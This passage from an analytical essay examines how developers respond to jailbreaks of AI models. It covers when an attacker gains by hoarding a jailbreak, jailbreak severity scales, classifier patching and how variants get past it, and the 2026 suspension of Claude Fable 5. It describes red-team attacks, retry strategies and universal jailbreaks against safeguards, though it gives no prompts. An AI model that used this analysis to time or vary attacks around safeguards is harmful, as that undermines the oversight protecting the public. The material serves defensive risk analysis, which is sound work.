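If this is negative, the attacker should not wait. The essay takes τ from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. That length was then doubling about every 4.3 months. The half-life h is unknown, so the table gives the best delay for several values of h.

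| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The median life of an undisclosed software flaw is roughly five years, according to research the essay cites. If jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits gains only about 20% on average and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A risk-averse attacker would probably not wait. The case for hoarding is strong only if jailbreaks last a year or more.

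How long a jailbreak keeps working seems to depend on the developer. An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that jailbreaks have a long half-life on that model. The half-life may be much shorter on models whose developers patch actively, but neither the essay nor FAR.AI's tests estimate it.

The result also depends heavily on how value grows. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by one unit, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). The attacker would then do best to wait indefinitely if h is longer than τ, and to use the jailbreak at once if h is shorter. If value levelled off because today's models are already good enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker would gain less by waiting. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes.

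The formula leaves out the attacker's own circumstances. Police may arrest the attacker, a group may break up, or a person may lose interest. In the running example, novices give up at a rate of 2 a year, so half are gone after 4.2 months. Combined with a jailbreak half-life of six months, this gives an effective half-life of about 2.5 months. The best delay is then zero, so such novices would use any jailbreak immediately. Hoarding makes sense for organisations that expect to exist for years, and the essay likewise discusses well-funded groups, though it gives no direct evidence that they are hoarding jailbreaks.

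The formula also gives the attacker only two choices, to use the jailbreak now or to save it. A careful attacker who could use it now without exposing it would have no reason to save it, so hoarding becomes more attractive as monitoring improves. A developer with very good monitoring might see few attacks partly because attackers are waiting, and could overestimate its safeguards as a result.

A hoarded jailbreak does not affect the response window until someone uses it. Its holder is most likely to release it just after the launch of a much more capable model, when the developer has the least experience of how people misuse that model. In the running example, a launch-day jailbreak leaves the developer a week longer than usual, but a more capable model would also speed up novices' work, which could easily cancel the extra time. The developer would get no warning from forums beforehand, so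 it would have to rely on its red team finding the same jailbreak independently.

### Rating severity

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *jef framework expansion giving back to the ai safety community*. The time spent rating a report counts towards response latency.

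Until 2026, each developer mostly judged the severity of jailbreaks by its own unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a flaw in the top category at one company might cause little concern at another. They add that companies have a motive to rate flaws too low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. The dispute between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5 then drew attention to the lack of a common scale.

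Anthropic published a draft of one in July 2026, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
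- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already produced something dangerous, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

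Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. In the uplift model, p_none has risen to equal p_pre, so there is no uplift. A rating therefore needs a date, and a developer may have to lower its estimate of the danger when competitors release equally capable models.

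In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the framework covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The framework rates severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each of these four factors from 0 to 3, and the sum gives a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

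The two scales have nearly the same structure, but 0DIN's own scale differs. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many topics the jailbreak works for, and 30% on the quality of the answers. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three topics, and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. The score describes the technique more than the danger, because none of the four measures compares the answers with what people could find elsewhere. The Log4Shell jailbreak, for example, would not lose its score merely because scanners had caught up.

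### From a score to a number of days

The table matches each axis of Anthropic's and the Forum's scales to the corresponding part of the risk model. It also gives an illustration from the running example, in which a jailbreak with no weaknesses leaves 35 days to respond.

| Anthropic's axis | The Forum's equivalent | Quantity in the risk model | Illustration | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How fast novices work with the jailbroken model (k1), and sometimes the damage per success (D) | 40% of the unguarded model's help | 113 days |
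| Breadth | Scope | Share of requests the jailbreak works on | 90% of requests | 196 days |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Extra time per request, even with the jailbreak | Half a day per request | 209 days |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Share of novices who have the jailbreak, and when they get it | Half of novices | 80 days |

The match is only approximate. Anthropic asks whether the output would speed up experts as well as novices, while the paper's uplift model covers only novices. A jailbreak that is hard to use might also prevent some attackers from using it at all, not just slow them down.

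The risk model multiplies a jailbreak's effects instead of adding them, so a jailbreak that gives 40% of the unguarded model's help and reaches only half of novices leaves more than two years to respond. Adding scores can work like multiplication if every extra point stands for the same factor, as when people add logarithms. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of its levels as exponential. But a plain sum also gives points to a public, easy-to-use jailbreak that achieves nothing, which Anthropic's rule for a capability gain of zero is meant to prevent.

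Neither scale gives a response time in days. Anthropic's draft sets none for any level, and the sum of the Forum's four scores only ranks jailbreaks. Two jailbreaks with the same total can have very different windows, and the same jailbreak can have a different window for each developer. To set a deadline, a developer has to estimate the underlying quantities and run the risk model.

Discoverability can also change overnight. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score the day it leaks. A low rating for a confidential report therefore reflects only the current situation, and a developer that gave the report low priority would be assuming that nobody else will find the jailbreak first. FAR.AI's results suggest that this assumption is unsafe for a model with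 hundreds of jailbreaks that cost under $300 each to find.

A more awkward problem is that both scales are for cyberattacks, while the calculation of a response window suits biological weapons better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for shared ratings for biological jailbreaks too. Until those exist, a developer that learns of such a jailbreak has to set its own criteria for judging severity, when the response window may already be open.

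Anthropic's draft accounts for repair time in one case. When a jailbreak exploits one of the model's fundamental capabilities and so has no near-term fix, reviewers may raise its severity rating. Such a jailbreak is no more harmful per day than one the developer could fix quickly, but it will keep working for longer.

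## How fast can a jailbreak be patched, and does the patch hold?

A well-prepared developer can train a new filter against a known jailbreak in under an hour. Testing and releasing it takes longer, and a patch that stops the reported attack may still let through a modified version of it.

### What a patch changes

In ordinary software, a security flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, which an engineer can correct, and the engineer can often show why the old exploit can no longer work on any input. Nobody can do this for most jailbreaks, because a language model refuses requests based on patterns it learned in training. Those patterns are spread over billions of parameters, and developers can't just find and correct the ones that let an attack through. Instead, they use examples to change how the system behaves, then test whether the change carries over to other inputs.

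A developer can patch a jailbreak without changing the model by adding examples of the attack to a classifier's training data and retraining the classifier. An input classifier scores each request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer. Retraining is fast because classifiers are usually much smaller than the model they protect. Since the model is unchanged, requests that the classifier doesn't block get the same answers as before.

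The developer can also retrain the model itself to refuse the attack, which is slower and may change its behaviour elsewhere. The crudest option is to change a filter or a threshold. A filter might block any text that matches a certain pattern. The threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks a request. Lowering it blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how OpenAI responded to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, which tested its safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product's engineering, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers. A few of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation, and engineers can fix these much as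 they fix ordinary software bugs.

### Training on variants of an attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of retraining a classifier within hours of an attack. Attackers had publicly broken even the best fixed defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that developers plan to notice new jailbreaks and adapt to them quickly.

Their strongest defence works as follows:

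1. The developer observes at least one successful example of an attack.
2. A second language model summarises the attack's strategy, then uses the same strategy to write new prompts for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts at it per strategy.
3. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
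4. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of prompts in the training data as before.

They built a benchmark of six published attack strategies to test this and four other defences. It covers three language models, including GPT-4o, all behind the same input classifier. For each strategy, the benchmark measures the success rate of new attacks of the same kind and of a modified version that the developer has never seen. The modifications imitate what an attacker might do to get round an updated defence.

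With a single example of each strategy to work from, fine-tuning the classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for modified versions. A defence based on text patterns cut the success rate more than fifteenfold for attacks of the same kind, but lost much more of its effect against modified versions than the fine-tuned classifier did.

The classifier's effectiveness depended mostly on the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on the observed examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds of attack. With the full set of variants, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

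The effect on harmless requests was small. All five defences made the system refuse more of them, and the fine-tuned classifier had the smallest increase. But the harmless requests came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations from which others had already removed inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline questions that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. The classifier was also trained on requests from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of its good result.

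Some of the generated variants were also faulty. In one published example, the second model was supposed to write an attack asking how to build a bomb, but its prompt asked how to build a warning signal for a community emergency plan. The training data labels this prompt as an attack, so it could teach the classifier to block harmless questions. A developer could reduce the problem by checking that each variant still gets a harmful answer before training on it.

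The study doesn't test how attackers respond. Peng and colleagues chose the modifications in advance, so nobody probed the retrained classifier for weaknesses. They warn that attackers who know about the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, but recognising one may take a long time, as the previous section showed.

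### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the method in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an early version of its classifiers. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of those in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a more realistic test than the benchmark, because real people wrote the second half of the prompts and the developer could not have known what they would try. It still somewhat overstates how well the patch holds, because those people were attacking the old classifier and had no reason to look for ways around the new one.

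Anthropic created the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in one to two hours. Deployment could add delays, in some cases of days. The technical work is therefore only a small part of the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic allows for adjusting its classifiers, and a developer that wants to respond faster may gain more by speeding up its release process than by speeding up training.

The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On a set of advanced biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could probably reverse this by adding harmless biology to the training data. If it didn't, and each new patch had the same effect, ten patches would leave the classifier blocking more than half of the set.

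### Published times to fix

Few developers publish how long they took to fix a particular jailbreak. Apart from Anthropic's classifier fix for Claude Fable 5 after the government intervened, the clearest fix times are for security flaws in AI agents, products that carry out tasks for a user.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, also says CAISI's tests led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

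Other fixes took longer. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw called AgentForger to OpenAI on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. On 18 June 2025, according to The Record, another security company, Radware, reported a flaw that let a malicious email extract a user's data. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, so the fix took seven weeks at most. It marked the flaw as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the report.

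These times don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because engineers can fix many such flaws in code. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives only an upper limit on repair time. Four private red-teaming organisations got access to the model's safeguards on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. If the model launched on 9 July, the date of the system card, no repair took more than 36 days, but any of them could have taken an hour or a month. Because the model was not yet public, OpenAI could also delay a repair without exposing anyone to the jailbreak.

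A median time to fix can mislead even when it is accurate, because it leaves out the flaws nobody fixed. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies players who defend their own AI systems and attack each other's using prompt injection, which plants instructions in text the system reads. When a breach led the player to change their defence, the median delay was 2.9 hours. But after 73% of breaches, the breached player made no recorded attack, test or change within a week. A company with a response team will probably do better than players who may have stopped playing, but a developer that reports a median time to fix should also report how many jailbreaks it has left open.

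### A first block and a tested fix

A tested fix can take weeks longer than a first block. A first block stops the reported attack most of the time, while a tested fix has also survived attempts by skilled people to get round it. Estimates of the response window therefore depend on how much protection the first block gives in the meantime.

Whether a patch holds depends on how often an attacker can retry. Peng and colleagues measured a 93.6% reduction in the success rate of modified attacks. If a jailbreak worked every time before the patch, that reduction would leave a success rate of 6.4%. An attacker would then succeed after about 16 tries on average, if attempts are independent.

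In the running example, risk would reach the threshold of one success a year on day 35 without any block. Suppose the first block arrives on day 3, and novices work eight hours a day and retry each request until it gets through. The table gives the day risk reaches the threshold, depending on how long each failed try takes.

| Success rate per try after the block | Ten minutes per failed try | One minute per failed try |
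|---|---|---|
| 6.4% (modified attacks, Peng and colleagues) | Day 110 | Day 40 |
| 0.53% (later attacks, Anthropic) | Never | Day 143 |
| 0.4% (attacks of the same kind, Peng and colleagues) | Never | Day 212 |

If each try takes the attacker ten minutes, even the weakest block gives the developer 75 more days to find a better one. That falls to five days if each try takes one minute, which is plausible if the attacker automates the work. At ten minutes per try, a patch has to bring the success rate below about 2.7% to keep risk under the threshold permanently.

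These figures exclude the effect of account bans, which would make retrying much harder. AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 and found that, by the end of the collaboration, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one. But retries are not independent. An attacker who finds a version that works can keep using it, so the average success rate over many versions may understate the danger.

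A tested fix takes repeated rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI and AISI met roughly once a week over about three months in 2025. AISI would attack a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again. AISI judged that the process substantially strengthened the full system.

A developer may also release a fix that nobody outside the company has checked. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. The day of the update should therefore not count as the end of the response latency in this case.

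### Testing the patching process before launch

A developer that plans to rely on patching needs evidence, before an emergency, that its patches will arrive on time and work. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer gathers jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and its bounty programme. It adds them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, all of which it updates every 24 hours. Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer can retrain a classifier well within a day but may not be able to deploy it that fast.

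Patching speed matters even if no jailbreak becomes public. Suppose the 4.8 days of delay per request in the running example come entirely from searching for jailbreaks that daily patches then remove. A novice spends 24 days finding a jailbreak, gets five answers in the day before it is patched, and then has to start searching again. If patches took longer, the novice would get more answers from each search.

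| Days until a patch stops the jailbreak | Answers per jailbreak | Annualised risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 150 | 2.44 |

With a threshold of one success a year, a developer must notice and patch each jailbreak within about 6.4 days. A developer that assumed daily patches in its safety case but took ten days would exceed the threshold even without a sudden failure of its safeguards. The one-month grace period can only apply to rare, severe jailbreaks, because if the developer took a month to patch every private jailbreak, its risk would never have been below the threshold.

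Clymer and colleagues treat the more frequent patching in the red-team test as a conservative proxy for real patching. This holds only if the developer sends the patching system just the successful requests that its ordinary monitoring would have caught. A grader scores every answer in the test, so the developer knows exactly which requests got through. If it sends all of them, the test measures how well patches work when the developer notices every jailbreak.

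Another difficulty is that red-teamers may find very few jailbreaks, which leaves few patches to evaluate. In that case, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several edited versions of each jailbreak and give each version to a different red-teamer, who plays out a separate scenario of what might have happened next. The developer gets many results from one discovery, so its estimate depends less on luck.

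If a patch fails against one in ten edited versions of a jailbreak, a red-teamer who tries one version has a 90% chance of missing the weakness. If twenty red-teamers each try a different version, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds it. But testing twenty versions of one jailbreak gives little evidence of how well the developer would patch a completely different one.

The result also depends on who writes the edits. The patch would look better than it is if the developer generated the test versions with the same method as the training data. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, the success rate after patching was 16 times as high for modified attacks as for attacks of the same kind. It would be better to have red-teamers write the edits, with access to the patched system.

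### Variants that get past a patch

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated testing to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. When blocking was switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI added further defences.

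The drop to zero applies only to that one attack. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards after each one. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, and often needed only hours to develop one. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

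Unlike an outside attacker, AISI knew the exact wording of the policies, could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outside attacker would need longer, but the result still suggests that patches for individual jailbreaks were not closing off the whole class.

Cyber jailbreaks may be especially hard to patch because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. On difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. This difference may help explain why AISI reported clear progress on biological safeguards in 2025 but kept finding cyber jailbreaks in 2026, though the models and methods also differed.

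A patch can still be worthwhile if attackers keep reusing old methods. In *What Victims Take Away*, after a breach, further attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time if the defender deployed no change, and less often if it did. The comparison uses 203 breaches in which the same family hit both the breached defender and other defenders, before and after the change. This controls for an attack becoming weaker or stronger against everyone, but the families in those cases were unusually popular.

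### Attacks on a general ability

Some jailbreaks depend on abilities that make the model useful, such as following complicated instructions. A classifier trained on examples can recognise the usual form of such an attack, but the model keeps the ability, and an attacker may find another way to exploit it. Removing the ability would make the product worse for everyone.

A classifier can share the weakness of the model it protects. Peng and colleagues used a small language model as their input classifier, and one of the six attacks got past it by exploiting an ability that both models had. For vulnerabilities that are difficult to patch, Anthropic lists options that include larger classifiers and classifiers that examine the model's internal workings instead of its text.

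OpenAI introduced a defence of the second kind with GPT-5.6. Classifiers monitor the internal activity of the two larger models in the family as those models write. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. This may be harder to evade by disguising the wording of a request, because the model still has to work out what the request means. AISI still repeatedly broke the system as a whole.

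### Regressions

Each model produces different patterns of internal activity, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for every model. Repairing one classifier does not automatically protect the other models. A developer that sells three models may have to make and test three repairs before the jailbreak stops working on all of them.

A patch can also disappear when the developer trains a new model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was vulnerable to a jailbreak written for its predecessor. To prevent this, developers can keep every known jailbreak and test each new version against all of them. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it does this with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

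Retraining can make a model much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the improvement came with a new model about two months later. On that schedule, a developer in the running example that could fix a jailbreak only in its next model would miss the 35-day window by several weeks, unless it had a temporary block.

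Reducing either wrongful refusals or unsafe answers can also increase the other. OpenAI tested the model's own refusals in biology, without the other safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but the share of unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. A developer that checked only for excessive refusals would have missed the increase in unsafe answers.

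### Blocking too much

A small increase in false positives affects many people because harmful requests are rare. If a patch wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the 100 million daily requests assumed earlier, it turns away 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop about 50 hazardous ones.

A developer may raise the threshold again after complaints from these users, and the jailbreak may then start to work more often without anyone noticing. The regression tests should therefore run after every threshold change, including changes meant only to reduce refusals.

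Strict safeguards do less harm to legitimate users who have an alternative when they are blocked. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this causes friction for legitimate users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and verified security researchers can apply for an access programme with looser restrictions.

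These alternatives could make a fast first block more practical. A developer could set a very strict threshold on the first day, send blocked requests to the weaker model, and relax the threshold once it had a more precise classifier. The weaker model must be unable to give dangerous help even when jailbroken, since otherwise attackers could jailbreak it instead.

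## What does withdrawing a model involve, and what happened with Claude Fable 5?

A developer that can't patch a jailbreak in time can keep the model online but make its classifiers stricter, send suspicious requests to a weaker model, disable tools, or admit only verified users. In June 2026, Anthropic instead suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone, three days after launch, because of a government order.

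### From stricter filters to suspension

A developer can make a classifier stricter within hours, or within days if it tests the change first, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. However, a developer that already blocks many harmless requests has less room to block more in an emergency. A stricter setting also doesn't stop a jailbreak that the classifier fails to recognise at all.

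A developer can start sending blocked requests to a weaker model immediately if it built the switch before launch. Fable 5 passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a worse model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The remaining risk depends on how much the weaker model helps an attacker.

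Many models can also use tools, for example to run code or browse websites. If a developer can switch these off separately, people who only want written answers will barely notice, but businesses that have automated work with the model will lose that automation. Disabling tools helps most when the danger comes from the model acting by itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AISI spent two extra days of testing extending a jailbreak of Fable 5 until it sometimes allowed several malicious steps with tools. Even when tools are disabled, an attacker can still copy code the model writes and run it by hand.

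Limiting access to verified users is quick only if the developer already knows who its users are. It also shuts out many people with good reasons to use the model, such as security staff at small firms. Some attackers will get through the checks anyway. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to gain access to a restricted Mythos model.

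Suspending a model takes hours and stops all new use, including harmless use. Attackers keep the answers they already have and can still use other companies' models.

The table applies each measure to the running example, using invented assumptions. A universal jailbreak appears, and the developer imposes the measure on day 3 and keeps it in force.

| Measure | Assumption | Day on which risk reaches one success a year |
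|---|---|---|
| None | | 35 |
| Stricter classifier | Stops 99% of tries, one minute per try | 80 |
| Stricter classifier | Stops 99% of tries, ten minutes per try | Never |
| Weaker model | Gives 40% of the stronger model's help | 108 |
| Weaker model | Gives 20% of the stronger model's help | Never |
| Tools disabled | Novices work half as fast | 79 |
| Verified users only | Half of novices get through | 81 |
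| Verified users only | One novice in ten gets through | Never |
| Suspension | Nobody has access | Never |

Even a restriction that some users get around gives the developer six to ten more weeks to find a proper fix. The table is optimistic in assuming that novices who lose access make no further progress, because they could switch to another model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous hacking abilities.

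A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed almost at once to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. It said the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a review of recent use found no case of anyone obtaining truly dangerous content. The security expert Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

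The government acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

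On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning. At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving either model, without a licence, to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

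Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, the models were offline by 10 pm. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, dates the notice to 12:50 am on 13 June. If that time is in UTC, Anthropic posted the notice about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

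Other companies had to act too. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Notion, which makes note and document software, removed Fable 5 from its product. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) reports that this interruption lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

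By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is. The company says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

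The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it. If modified versions got through 16 times as often, as in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, a success rate of 1% would become 16%.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main argument was that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only unblocked routine defensive work within the safety margin. It also objected to the process, because the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall.

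The government never published its order or its reasons, but two news agencies saw Lutnick's letter. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that officials feared use of Anthropic's models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without explaining how the jailbreak increased it.

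David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had imposed it "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites officials who called the order a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. That conflicts with the claim that Anthropic had only 90 minutes, unless officials counted the earlier calls and Anthropic's source counted only the formal deadline.

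An official also told Axios that the government was not treating other models the same way because none of them exceeded the level of Mythos. This answers part of Anthropic's argument, since the government was worried about what the bypass might unlock, while Anthropic's comparison concerned what Amazon's researchers had actually obtained. A technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and the direct way to test this would be to try it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparisons it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

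The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had gained access, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had lost some of the government's trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users.

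Most of the outside security researchers who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, quotes her conclusion that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She regarded the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and as the most valuable help an AI model can give a defender. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution, but she also had an advantage over the other commentators. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

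An open letter asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, 126 people had signed it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

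Two critics of the letter found it inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, pointed out that some of the signatories had earlier presented Mythos's hacking abilities as a threat and were now playing them down. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Calling a model unexceptional is somewhat at odds with calling its loss dangerous for defenders. Still, the signatories could reasonably object to losing even a modest advantage when the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

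Anthropic blocked the reported technique, so Sacks was right that a fix was possible and Moussouris was too pessimistic about one. But the fix made the model less useful for everyday programming, as she had predicted.

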